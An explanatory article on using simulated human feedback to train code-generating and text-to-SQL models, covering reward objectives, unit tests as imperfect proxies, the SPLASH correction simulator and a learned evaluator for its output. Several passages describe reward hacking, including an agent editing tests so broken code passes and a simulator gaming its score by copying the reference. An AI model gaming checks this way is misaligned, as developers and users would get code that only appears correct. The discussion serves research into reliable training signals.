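# Simulated human feedback as a training signal for code-generating models

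## How human corrections become a training signal

Simulated human feedback is feedback that a machine-learning model produces in place of a person. Researchers use it to train other models, including code-generating models, which are language models that write programs and database queries. People who use a code-generating model notice its mistakes and can often explain how to fix them, and developers can train the model on those explanations. Because human corrections are slow and expensive to collect, researchers gather a small number, train a second model to imitate or predict them, and use it to generate the rest. The second model may produce a written correction, a score, or the next message of a simulated user. In every case, the feedback represents *user intent*, which is what a person wants the code or query to do, including requirements they never wrote down.

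### What a request leaves unsaid

Suppose an analyst at a film-rental company asks a database tool for the "average rental price per day". *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) illustrates this request with two films that each cost 6 dollars to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging each film's daily price gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2.00 dollars. Dividing the average price by the average rental length gives 6/4 = 1.50 dollars. Both calculations fit the words, and neither produces an error message. When Xu and colleagues gave the request to four models, all four computed the first figure, and only two mentioned that there was a choice. Other requests leave open which column a word refers to. In an example from *AmbiSQL* (2025), "oldest user" could mean the user of greatest age or the one who registered first.

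Requests for changes to a program have the same gap. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "this crashes on empty input—fix it." The developer has reported a failure but hasn't said whether the program should return an empty result, show a message, or ask for the input again. Kim and colleagues sorted 718 opening messages from real sessions between developers and coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) by the information in them. They found that 88% of the messages contained a problem statement and little or nothing else. Only 5% stated the desired behaviour of a bug fix or the motive behind a new feature. When Kim and colleagues added the desired behaviour to bug reports, models fixed 8 percentage points more of the bugs, whereas adding steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference.

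Longer and more careful reports have gaps too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 112 highly underspecified issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. In 37% of them, the missing information was about the approach or constraints that should guide the fix.

Kim and colleagues looked only at the first message of each session, so some developers may well have supplied the rest later by objecting to what the agent did. A *correction* is a person's statement of what is wrong with an output and how to change it. The analyst who wanted 1.50 dollars might reply, "no, divide by the average rental length", which adds a part of her intent that was missing from her request.

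### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

The film request is a case of text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The model receives the question and the database's schema (its tables, columns and the links between them). *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) defines the task as writing a query that returns the correct answer when it runs. Annotators usually record one reference query for each question, the *gold query*, and a program compares its result with that of the model's query. When a question is ambiguous, the reading behind the gold query counts as correct by convention. From BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, Xu and colleagues picked out 79 questions that had two valid readings with different answers. Accepting either reading raised the accuracy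 of their four models from 25% to 57%. The sample is small and they chose it for its ambiguity, but on such questions a model's score mostly measures agreement with the annotators.

The usual check for ordinary programs is a unit test, a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A test for the crash above might run the code on an empty list and check that it returns an empty list. Researchers often report *pass@1*, the share of problems for which a single sampled program passes the unit tests.

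Developers have two main ways to turn such material into a better model. In supervised fine-tuning they collect pairs of an input and a good output, and adjust the model so that it gives the good output a higher probability. Reinforcement learning needs no good output to copy. The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, writes its own outputs, some procedure gives each output a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. The usual objective is

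maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is the policy π's output, and r(x, y) is the reward for that output. E[ ] is the average over the training requests and the outputs that the policy samples. π₀ is the starting model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the policy and averages each output's log-probability under π minus its log-probability under π₀. The result is zero if the two models agree on every probability. The developer sets β, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The larger β is, the more heavily drift counts relative to the reward.

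According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is there because a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the result in language models as poor or unnatural text that the reward model rates highly.

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the policy that maximises the objective. It multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model writes each of the two film queries half the time, and the reward is 1 for the 2.00-dollar reading and 0 for the other, the best policy writes the rewarded query about 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. These percentages are the same whether the analyst wanted 2.00 or 1.50, because her intent affects the formula only through r.

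Many recent training recipes drop the KL term (β = 0). Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples, and argues that rewards from a fixed check, such as a test, are much less prone to over-optimisation than those from learned reward models. That is less reassuring when the reward comes from simulated feedback, because the simulator is also a learned model.

### Three uses of simulated feedback

Simulated feedback can enter training as text. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) studies a text-to-SQL system that writes a query and explains it to the user in plain words. The user answers with a correction such as "use location name instead of location description". An error-correction model then reads the question, the faulty query and the correction, and writes a new query. Training that model takes many corrections,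 and a *feedback simulator*, a model that writes corrections as a person would, can produce them in bulk. The simulator receives both the faulty query and the gold (correct) query, and describes the difference in a user's words.

The training signal can also be a score for choosing among outputs or training examples. A *critic* is a model that reads an output, or the record of an agent's work, and predicts how good it is. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained one on records of real sessions between people and coding agents. A developer can use such a critic to rank several attempts at one task and keep the best, without changing the policy. The developer can also use it to choose past sessions for supervised fine-tuning, which does change the policy, but only by selecting from work that already exists.

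In reinforcement learning, the score can serve directly as the reward r(x, y), and the policy keeps generating new outputs as it is trained to raise the score. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge for web pages whose scores are used this way. The judge opens the generated page in a live browser, clicks through it as a user might, and scores what happens.

A model may also play the user during reinforcement learning. Such a *user simulator* makes requests, answers questions and reacts to the agent's work. The agents in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), for instance, can explore a database, ask the user a clarifying question, or submit a query. An agent can practise asking questions only if something answers them, and a model is the practical choice over many thousands of training runs. The simulator need not provide the reward, which may still come from comparing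 the agent's query with the gold query.

### From intent to trained policy

Whichever use a developer chooses, what the user wants reaches the policy through four steps, and part of it can drop out at each.

1. From intent to correction: people misstate or leave out part of what they want, and Yan and colleagues found inaccurate and incomplete descriptions of errors among the human corrections they worked with.
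2. From correction to simulator: the simulator learns from a small sample, often of complaints about a single model's mistakes, and may write poor corrections for the mistakes of another.
3. From simulator to training signal: the conversion discards detail, as when a score of 0.6 replaces an account of which requirement the code missed.
4. From signal to trained policy: training increases whatever the signal measures, and the policy may arrive at outputs that score well for reasons no user cares about.

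Anything a developer can measure, such as a test result, a critic's score or an edit that the user kept, is a *proxy* for intent. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this is true of every check on a coding agent, and that training against a proxy widens the gap between it and the intent. The extreme case is *reward hacking*, which *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) defines as exploiting flaws in a reward function to score highly without fulfilling the objective behind it. For example, an agent might edit the tests so that its broken code passes.

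The chain from human corrections to a trained policy is long, so success at an early step does not guarantee success at the end. *Simulator fidelity* is how closely simulated feedback matches what people would say or judge. *Faithfulness to intent* is how far the trained policy does what users want, rather than what the proxy rewards. Suppose a critic learned from reviewers who only checked whether a figure looked plausible. If it copies them perfectly, its fidelity is perfect, but it will approve an answer of $2.00 for the analyst who needed $1.50. A policy trained against this critic will learn to produce plausible figures, whether or not they are correct.

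Yan and colleagues use a template of the form "find [correct column] in place of [wrong column]", which has low fidelity because few people talk like that, but which identifies the right repair. A model trained on such sentences could still learn to fix queries as users wish, provided it can also handle the way they actually phrase things. Comparing simulated corrections with human ones therefore measures only fidelity. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the trained policy's output and from the users who requested it.

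### Why unit tests do not settle the matter

Rewarding the policy for passing tests, or for matching the gold query's result, needs no simulator, and such rewards are easy to compute, but they are also proxies. *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that a correct patch must pass the developers' tests, but a patch that passes them may still be wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework, in which the change concerned escaping, the rewriting of special characters so that a browser treats them as text. The tests checked only the escaped text, so a patch passed all of them even though it omitted a necessary change further on, in the code that processes web addresses.

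A *false positive* is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts as right, and in reinforcement learning it rewards the model for a mistake. The standard text-to-SQL reward is 1 if the model's query returns the same result as the gold query and 0 otherwise. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for false positives under this reward. In one example, the gold query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of single items. The results matched only because each of that customer's orders contained one item. Over a pilot run of 300 training steps, a program that tests whether two queries are equivalent rejected 32.8% of the positive rewards on average, and the share did not fall as the model improved.

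That percentage counts departures from the gold query, which may itself be wrong. SQL experts reviewed 2,500 BIRD training questions for Zhu and colleagues and corrected the gold query in 52% of them. The share of rewards that misrepresent what a user wanted could therefore be higher or lower than a third. A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. *Beyond Correctness* calls a correct answer that leaves an ambiguity unresolved an "ungrounded success". A model that guesses the first analyst's reading of "per day" will fail the next analyst, who means the other.

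Many requests also come without tests. *Aletheia* (2026) points out that self-contained code with tests is scarce even in curated collections of competitive-programming problems, and that writing tests by hand does not scale. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that unit tests can be a poor fit for non-technical users and for tasks outside traditional software engineering. Wang and colleagues observe that real sessions generally leave no clean record of success or failure, only later and noisier signs, such as whether a project accepted the change. They also want a successful change to do more than pass tests. People should be able to review and maintain it, and it should save the user work.

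*The Verification Horizon* rates tests as cheap to run and fairly hard to game, but says they cover only a small part of the intent behind a task. It rates language-model judges as cheap to run and closer to that intent, but says a policy that keeps improving can exploit them. It rates expert review as close to intent and hard to game, but impossible to scale. These are the Qwen Team's general judgements, not measurements, and a particular test suite or judge may do better or worse. Like a model judge, simulated feedback can address requirements that no test covers, but the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

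## Simulating corrections to database queries

Yan and colleagues built a feedback simulator that writes corrections in place of a user during the error-correction model's training. They trained the simulator on SPLASH, a dataset of human corrections to the output of a *parser*, a model that turns questions into SQL.

### The human corrections in SPLASH

Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, built SPLASH from Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset with 200 databases and a gold query for every question. To collect a real system's mistakes, they ran a parser called Seq2Struct on the questions and kept the queries that did not match the gold query. Seq2Struct was among the best parsers of mid-2019, but it got more than half of Spider's development questions wrong.

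Ten crowd workers then wrote the corrections. They knew no SQL and didn't see any. For each item they read the question, an overview of the tables with two example rows from each, and an explanation of the wrong query in plain steps, such as "find the name, salary of instructor table for which dept_name equals Math". A program produced these explanations from 57 templates. If the steps did not answer the question, the worker wrote what was wrong and how to fix it in at most 15 words. Each annotation took six minutes on average, or about 540 hours for the 5,409 items. A second group of workers then paraphrased the corrections, which doubled the collection to 9,314 pairs of question and correction.

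One item asks for all locations whose names contain the word "film". The parser returned their addresses, and the correction reads, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". Most mistakes were similarly small. In more than 78% of cases, three or fewer edits separated the wrong query from the gold one, so a short sentence can often describe the whole repair. Elgohary and colleagues read a sample of 200 corrections and judged that 81.5% described the full repair, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% only rephrased the question.

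The workers also differed from ordinary users in that they had no question of their own and had to infer what someone else wanted from that person's question. The explanations they read also shaped their wording. The explanations express SQL's "group by" as "for each", and Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021) observe in *NL-EDIT* that the human corrections never use "group by". A simulator that copied SPLASH perfectly would therefore sound like paid readers of one explanation format, who may or may not sound like an analyst with her own database.

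### What the simulator receives

Suppose a user asks "Which locations are on Mill Street?" and the parser wrongly selects the column of location descriptions instead of the column of location names. The simulator receives five inputs.

| Input | In the example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which locations are on Mill Street? |
| Schema | table `locations` with the columns `location_id`, `location_name`, `location_description`, `street` |
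| Wrong query | `SELECT location_description FROM locations WHERE street = 'Mill Street'` |
| Explanation of the wrong query | find the location description of locations table for which street equals Mill Street |
| Gold query | `SELECT location_name FROM locations WHERE street = 'Mill Street'` |

From these it should produce the sort of sentence a SPLASH worker would write, such as "use location name instead of location description". A deployed system also has the first four inputs, but not the fifth, the gold query, which would make correction unnecessary.

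The simulator is T5, a language model pretrained to turn one text into another, which Yan and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,829 SPLASH examples in about ten hours on one GPU. Before fine-tuning, they removed examples whose repair would add or remove a whole subquery (a query inside another query, or joined to one). This excluded 652 training examples and 92 of the 962 test examples. The human corrections for such mistakes were often poor, and one reads, in full, "don't repeat". All the results therefore exclude a kind of mistake that people found hard to describe.

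### Three ways to describe the repair

The simulator has three versions. Each receives the question, the schema and the explanation, and they differ only in how the input presents the repair.

- In the first version, the input contains the wrong query and the gold query in full, and the simulator has to find the difference.
- In the second, a program compares the two queries clause by clause, a method from *NL-EDIT*. Anything that appears only in the wrong query becomes a removal, and anything that appears only in the gold query becomes an addition. For the Mill Street query, the list is: in SELECT, remove "location description"; in SELECT, add "location name".
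- In the third, a program turns the edits into a stiff English sentence, "find location name in place of location description", and the simulator only needs to paraphrase it.

Yan and colleagues chose the third version. Its simulated corrections had an average score of 0.535 from a separately trained evaluator, which compares each correction with the templated sentence for the same repair. The edit list scored 0.518 and the pair of queries 0.491. They suggest that the pair of queries scored lowest because the model has to infer the repair from it, while the other two inputs state the repair directly. They also suggest that the sentence scored higher than the edit list because T5 was trained on ordinary text, which a sentence resembles more than a code-like list does.

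The scores are close, though, and the evaluator may score a simulator higher if its input is the same sentence the evaluator uses as its reference. The training experiments used only the templated version, so the other two might have trained an equally good error-correction model.

A SPLASH example shows the differences. The question is "How many dogs went through any treatments?" The wrong query counts the rows in a table of breeds, while the gold query counts the distinct dogs in a table of treatments. The repair must therefore change the table and count each dog only once. The human correction, "Change breeds table with treatments table", covers only the first part. The simulator that received both queries also left out the second part, while the corrections from the other two versions called for the number of distinct dogs. In this example, the templated simulator's correction was less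 like the human one but more complete.

The first version could also give wrong instructions. For a question about cars that had 8 cylinders or were produced before 1980, its correction was to remove the condition on the year, when only the number in that condition needed to change.

### Corrections for a second parser's mistakes

SPLASH contains the mistakes of one parser, Seq2Struct, and error-correction models trained on it do worse on the mistakes of other parsers. The best model in Elgohary and colleagues' experiments corrected 25.2% of Seq2Struct's wrong queries, but only 14.6% of a sample of 179 from EditSQL, a more accurate parser. The later model in *NL-EDIT* corrected 41% of Seq2Struct's wrong queries, 28% of EditSQL's and 21% of RAT-SQL's, the most accurate parser of the three. Human corrections for each new parser would again take six minutes each.

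Yan and colleagues ran EditSQL on Spider's training questions and had the simulator write corrections for EditSQL's mistakes, which gave them around 2,400 new training examples. They then trained three error-correction models, again versions of T5. One learned from the human corrections in SPLASH alone, one from SPLASH and the simulated corrections, and one from SPLASH and the raw templated sentences for the same EditSQL mistakes. Each model reads a correction along with the question, the schema and the explanation, and learns to write the gold query.

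People wrote the corrections in both test sets, so a model can do better on them only if what it learned from simulated sentences carries over to human ones. This makes it a stronger test than comparing the sentences themselves. A repair counts as correct if the new query matches the gold query, including values such as "Mill Street". The table also gives the share of queries that ended up closer to or further from the gold query, measured by the number of edits still needed.

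| Training data | EditSQL test: correct | Closer | Further | SPLASH test: correct | Closer | Further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLASH only | 25.70% | 59.86% | 23.23% | 31.15% | 71.03% | 12.30% |
| SPLASH and templated sentences | 25.70% | 56.69% | 26.05% | 31.15% | 71.49% | 14.82% |
| SPLASH and simulated corrections | 29.22% | 61.97% | 19.71% | 33.10% | 74.14% | 11.49% |

The gains are small when counted in queries. The SPLASH test set has 870 items after the removals, so the rise from 31.15% to 33.10% is 17 more correct queries (288 instead of 271). Yan and colleagues do not state the size of the EditSQL test set, but their percentages fit 284 items, in which case the rise from 25.70% to 29.22% would be ten more correct queries (83 instead of 73). Another of their results is consistent with that count. When EditSQL could ask for a correction after a mistake, its accuracy on Spider's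 1,034 development questions rose from 75.14% to 76.11% with the simulated training data, a gain of ten questions.

They ran everything with a single random seed and report no significance test. The totals alone don't show whether a gain of ten queries is more than chance. If the new model repaired ten queries that the old one missed and lost none, chance would be an unlikely explanation (a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split this lopsided, yields p of about 0.002). If it gained 30 and lost 20, the percentages would be the same but p would be about 0.2. The SPLASH items are also not independent. Before the removals, the 962 test items came from only 325 distinct wrong queries, so one newly learned repair could account for several of the 17.

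A smaller problem concerns partial repairs, which Yan and colleagues say the simulated corrections improved by 5 to 8 points on EditSQL's mistakes. Their table shows gains that large only over the model trained on templated sentences. Compared with training on SPLASH alone, the share of queries that ended up closer to the gold query was 2.1 points higher, and the share that ended up further from it was 3.5 points lower.

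The templated sentences are still a useful control, because an error-correction model can learn a parser's typical mistakes without using the user's feedback. *NL-EDIT* reports that its model still repaired 19.8% of the queries when the feedback was removed from its input. The 2,400 new examples might therefore have helped only by exposing the model to EditSQL's mistakes. But the templated examples contained the same mistakes and gold queries, and accuracy did not change, so if the gain is real, it came from the wording of the feedback.

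Yan and colleagues suspect that sentences unlike those of real users interfere with learning to interpret natural corrections. Templates have worked elsewhere, however. For *NL-EDIT*, researchers made 50,000 artificial examples by altering gold queries at random and attaching a templated correction to each. When they trained on these first and then on SPLASH, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 41.2%. In preliminary runs, this order had worked better than mixing the artificial examples with SPLASH. Yan and colleagues added their templated sentences to the human ones, so perhaps templates work better when used before human corrections than alongside them. But the two studies also used different models and amounts of artificial data, so the order may not explain the difference in results.

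Simulated corrections could be worded naturally and still be inaccurate. In one example, EditSQL wrote an incorrect query for the number of actors from Iran who had played in films by Jim Jarmusch. The gold query counts each actor once and checks the director's name. The simulated correction included actors from Iran and the director's name, but it also included the film's name, which the gold query does not check, and left out counting each actor once. The model trained on such examples still repaired a test query with the same pattern of errors, while the model trained on SPLASH alone failed to repair it.

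### Training with fewer human corrections

In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues tested how many human corrections the method needs. They kept 20%, 10% or 5% of SPLASH's training data, trained the simulator on that part, and had it write the corrections for the rest. They then trained the error-correction model on the human and simulated corrections together. The percentages are approximate, since the two larger settings kept 1,639 and 836 of the 6,829 examples, or closer to 24% and 12%.

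Yan and colleagues call the error-correction model's performance comparable to training on all the human corrections, and it improved as the human share grew. Templated sentences helped in this setting too, though less than the simulated corrections, so even a stilted description of the repair may be better than none when human examples are this scarce.

The simulator itself got only slightly worse with less training data. On the evaluator's scale, its average fell from 0.535 with all the data to 0.516 with 20%, 0.491 with 10% and 0.497 with 5%. The two lowest scores are about the same as the version with both queries reached with all of SPLASH. The templated sentence is probably much of the reason the drop was so small. It already specifies what to change, so the simulator only has to learn from the human examples how people phrase corrections, and a few hundred examples may be enough for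 that.

The percentages somewhat overstate the saving in human work. Yan and colleagues used SPLASH's development set, which has 810 more human-annotated examples, to tune the evaluator that selects the simulator, and they kept the same settings in the low-data runs. More importantly, the saving applies only to the corrections. Every example still needed a gold query, which a person had to write for Spider.

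### Why the simulator needs the gold query

The simulator can only put into words a decision that the annotator already made in the gold query, so it cannot reveal what a user wants. In the Mill Street example, the simulated correction requests the location name because the gold query selects that column, although the question does not mention names. If the annotator had thought the user wanted descriptions, the two queries would be swapped and the simulator would write the opposite correction just as fluently.

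Simulated feedback can still teach a useful skill. A developer who has the gold query could train the parser on the question directly, but that would not prepare the system for a user who objects to an answer. The error-correction model learns to connect an objection with a change to the query. After deployment, the system relies on users to explain what they meant, so it no longer needs the gold query.

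The SPLASH workers worked without the gold query, so they could recognize correct queries that differed from it. They marked 279 such queries as correct, and when Elgohary and colleagues inspected these, they found that the workers were right about 95.5% of them. In one case, one query selected prices "between 10 and 20" and the other selected prices of at least 10 and at most 20, which is equivalent. When Elgohary and colleagues collected corrections for 200 of EditSQL's supposed mistakes, 21 turned out to be valid alternatives.

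A simulator that receives such a pair will describe an unnecessary repair. If one in ten of EditSQL's mistakes on the training questions were also valid queries, about 240 of the 2,400 simulated corrections would be unnecessary, and Yan and colleagues describe no human check that would have removed them. Errors in the gold queries, which were common in BIRD, would also pass into the corrections. Spider's error rate may be lower, but its gold queries also determine which repairs count as successful in the tests.

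Yan and colleagues trained their error-correction model on the simulated corrections by supervised fine-tuning. The simulator gave no reward, so the model could not learn to exploit it through reward hacking. In the Jarmusch example, however, the model learned to count each actor once although the correction did not ask for it. A few such examples may be good practice, since real users also leave things out, but too many would teach the model to rely less on corrections when choosing a query.

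The method also requires a program that can compare two SQL queries clause by clause and list the edits that turn one into the other, because the templated sentence depends on that list. Yan and colleagues tested only text-to-SQL, and they expect that other tasks would first need a formal representation of both the model's answer and the right one. Two Python programs can do the same job but share almost no lines, so a list of their differences may be little help in working out what a user would want changed.

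## Checking that a simulated correction says the right thing

Yan and colleagues wanted each simulated correction to sound like a real user and to describe the right repair. Pretrained language models have made the first much easier, but a fluent sentence can still name the wrong column. For the Mill Street query, the incorrect "use street instead of location description" reads as well as the correct "use location name instead of location description", and a simulator that generates one word at a time can produce the incorrect sentence by choosing a single wrong word. Because the gold query in the training example stays the same, an error-correction model trained on the incorrect sentence learns to select location names when the user asks for streets.

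### Why BLEU and BERTScore miss the error

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that a sentence shares with a reference, and lowers the score if the sentence is shorter than the reference. The wrong correction scores high because five of its six words also occur in the right one. If a user wrote "I wanted the names, not the descriptions", that sentence would share no words with the reference and score about zero.

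Similarly, for the question about dogs and treatments, the simulated correction that left out half the repair had a BLEU score of 0.308, while the two complete corrections scored 0.063 and 0.065. The incomplete correction repeats eight words in a row from the templated sentence.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A pretrained language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence, and the metric matches tokens with similar vectors. This works well for synonyms, but the names of two columns in the same database can also have similar vectors. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the metric, reports that the metric has difficulty detecting factual errors. For the question about cars with 8 cylinders or from before 1980, only one of the three simulated corrections stated both conditions correctly,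 and it scored lowest on both BERTScore and BLEU.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a translation benchmark, found the same weakness. It kept each machine translation fixed and replaced the names in the reference with others of the same type, such as one painter with another. BERTScore should have fallen, but it rose in 95% of cases. Two newer metrics, trained on human judgements of translations, still failed in 23% and 27% of cases. This isn't quite the same test, because the benchmark altered the reference rather than the translation, but it also depends on telling one name from another.

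### How the evaluator scores a correction

Yan and colleagues trained their own evaluator to detect such differences. It compares the simulated correction with a templated sentence, here "find location name in place of location description". The templates are cleaner references than human corrections and are available even for mistakes that no person has annotated.

The first steps resemble BERTScore. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, turns every token of both sentences into a vector. The evaluator computes the cosine similarity of each pair of tokens, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then takes two averages:

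- Precision is the average, over the tokens of the correction, of each token's best match in the template. It falls when the correction mentions something that the template does not.
- Recall is the average, over the tokens of the template, of each token's best match in the correction. It falls when the correction leaves something out.

The score s is the mean of precision and recall. This example uses invented similarities and only the words that distinguish the columns, "name" and "description". In the right correction, each word matches its counterpart at 0.9, so precision, recall and the score are all 0.9. In the altered correction, "description" still matches at 0.9, but the best match for "name" is "street", at 0.3. Precision, recall and the score are then all (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

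Training widens the gap between such pairs. For every human correction, Yan and colleagues made 50 altered copies by replacing its column names, table names or values with random ones. They trained the evaluator with a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, m − s(right) + s(altered))

The margin m is the gap the developer wants between the two scores. With a margin of 0.4, the loss for the example is 0.4 − 0.90 + 0.60 = 0.1, so training pushes the scores further apart. Once the gap reaches 0.4, this loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on it. The full loss adds a small penalty on the sum of all the similarities, which encourages each token to match only a few others. Yan and colleagues tried several margins and found that 0.1 worked best. The example pair would already count as separated with that margin.

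The hinge loss trains the evaluator on which sentence should score higher, but not on which words make the difference, so a second loss sets targets for the similarity between words. A program uses approximate string matching to find the words in the human correction that correspond to column and table names in the template. The target similarity is 1 for each matched pair and 0 for the other pairs in the same row or column of the similarity table. Training penalises the squared distance from these targets. A similarity of 0.9 between "name" and "name" adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the loss, whereas a similarity of 0.5 between "name" and "description" adds 0.5² = 0.25. The evaluator thus learns to distinguish column names even when they are related.

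Scoring pairs each token with at most one other token and gives some parts of the template more weight than others. Users who want a different column usually name the new one but may not mention the old one, so the new column has a weight of 0.9 and the old one 0.1. With these weights, the altered correction's average score drops from 0.60 to 0.36. If the error were in the old column instead, the score would be 0.84.

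Random replacements rarely produce a reversal, such as "use location description instead of location name", which has the same words as the correct feedback but describes the opposite repair. Each column name can still be matched to its counterpart, so the score could fall only because word order affects RoBERTa's vectors.

### Two tests with different results

In the first test, the evaluator ranked each human correction in SPLASH's development set against 50 altered copies. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The evaluator reached 0.88, BLEU 0.57 and BERTScore 0.55, while a random order would give about 0.09. The evaluator therefore put the human correction first at least 76% of the time, while BLEU did so at most 57% of the time. The 0.88 is probably slightly too high, because Yan and colleagues had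 also used this measure on this set to choose which trained evaluator to keep.

In the second test, computer science graduate students rated the corrections that the three simulators wrote for each of 50 examples from the development set. The students saw both queries and used a scale from 1 (totally incorrect) to 5 (correct, complete and easy to follow). The evaluator's rank correlation with their ratings was only 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. BERTScore's correlation was 0.08 and BLEU's was 0.03.

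The second test is too small to support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that their evaluator substantially outperforms the other two metrics on both tests. If the correlation covers all 150 corrections and they are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.19 runs from about 0.03 to 0.34, which includes BERTScore's result.

The evaluator can do well on one test and poorly on the other because the two tests contain different errors. An altered copy keeps the human wording but swaps in a random name, which may have nothing to do with the question. The simulators receive the right names as input, and in the published examples they more often omit a step or garble a condition. The students' scale depends heavily on such faults. A correction with the right operations gets a 3 if it is incomplete and a 4 if it includes one unnecessary operation. Swapping a name neither removes nor adds a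 step, so the evaluator had no training on these distinctions.

The simulators' corrections were also sometimes nearly identical. Two of the three corrections for the dog question differ by a few words, and the evaluator scored them 0.528 and 0.529. A student would probably rate them equally, and even a good metric would order such pairs more or less at random.

In the parallel case of text summarisation, *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that artificially inserted errors had a different distribution from the errors that summarisation models actually make. Detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on the real ones.

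### What a correlation of 0.19 can support

Yan and colleagues used the score only to choose among three versions of the simulator and among the copies saved during training. They could therefore average it over hundreds of corrections, so that random errors in the individual scores mostly cancelled. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes the same effect in metrics like BERTScore, whose results were steadier for whole translation systems than for single sentences. A systematic bias, such as the evaluator favouring wording close to the template, would not cancel. The choice of metric also mattered, since BLEU would have ranked their chosen version last.

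The score is much less useful for judging a single correction. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the higher-scoring of two corrections would have the higher rating only about 56% of the time. If a developer discarded the lower-scoring half of the simulated corrections, about 44% of those discarded would be of above-average quality.

Yan and colleagues left using the score as a reward for the simulator to future work. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) analyses this kind of situation. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the starting model. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the base policy's.

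A correlation of 0.19 would be enough to count as a proxy, although Laidlaw and colleagues do not use rank correlation. But a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy, because the correlation may not hold on new kinds of output. The simulator would have to stay close to its starting point, so it could improve only a little. Even a high correlation would not make the reward safe to optimise. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports reward hacking in simulated environments where the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated.

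The templated simulator could exploit this reward by copying the reference sentence, which is part of its input, word for word. Each token would then match itself, and the score would be close to the maximum of 1, far above its usual average. The copied sentences would describe the right repair, but Yan and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when they added the same templated sentences to SPLASH. A penalty for moving away from the original simulator might prevent such copying, as might a second reward for natural wording.

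### Limiting what a simulated user may reveal

Developers can restrict what a simulator says in advance instead of scoring its sentences afterwards. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a benchmark where text-to-SQL systems question a simulated user before writing a query. Its simulator answers questions rather than writing corrections like those in SPLASH, so a typical fault is revealing too much. The simulator has access to the gold query, and a system that asked for the correct SQL might receive it.

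To create the tasks, annotators removed information from clear requests or from the documentation. They linked each gap to the part of the gold query that fills it. One request is for the museum artifacts that "need urgent care", and the gold query ranks artifacts by a vulnerability score. When a system asks a question, the simulator answers in two stages.

1. A language model assigns the question to one of three actions. AMB is for questions about the annotated gaps. LOC is for other reasonable questions, for instance about formatting, and the simulator then searches a syntax tree of the gold query for the relevant part. UNA is for questions it should refuse, such as requests for the gold query or for step-by-step help.
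2. A language model writes a reply that fits the action, either an answer in ordinary language or a refusal.

If the system asks what "urgent care" means, it learns that the vulnerability score decides the ranking, but it has to ask separately for the formula. The benchmark's conversational mode also limits the number of questions, by default to the number of gaps plus three.

The second-stage prompt still contains the whole gold query, so the model could reveal it despite its instructions. *ABISS* (2026), a later benchmark with a similar design, gives its second stage only fragments of the query.

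Huo and colleagues tested the simulator on 2,100 questions that seven annotators wrote to cover all three actions. They compared it with a simulator that used a single prompt containing the gold query, a list of the gaps and an instruction to answer nothing else. The table shows the share of replies that language-model judges rated acceptable.

| Model behind the simulator | Questions to refuse: single prompt | Questions to refuse: two stages | Questions about gaps: single prompt | Questions about gaps: two stages |
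|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.3% | 87.3% | 89.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.6% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 95.0% |

Most of the benefit of using two stages comes from fewer refusals. Huo and colleagues compare a failure rate of up to 67.4% for the single prompt with one as low as 2.7% for the two stages, but those figures are for different models. The rate fell from 67.4% to 4.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 22.7% to 2.7% for GPT-4o.

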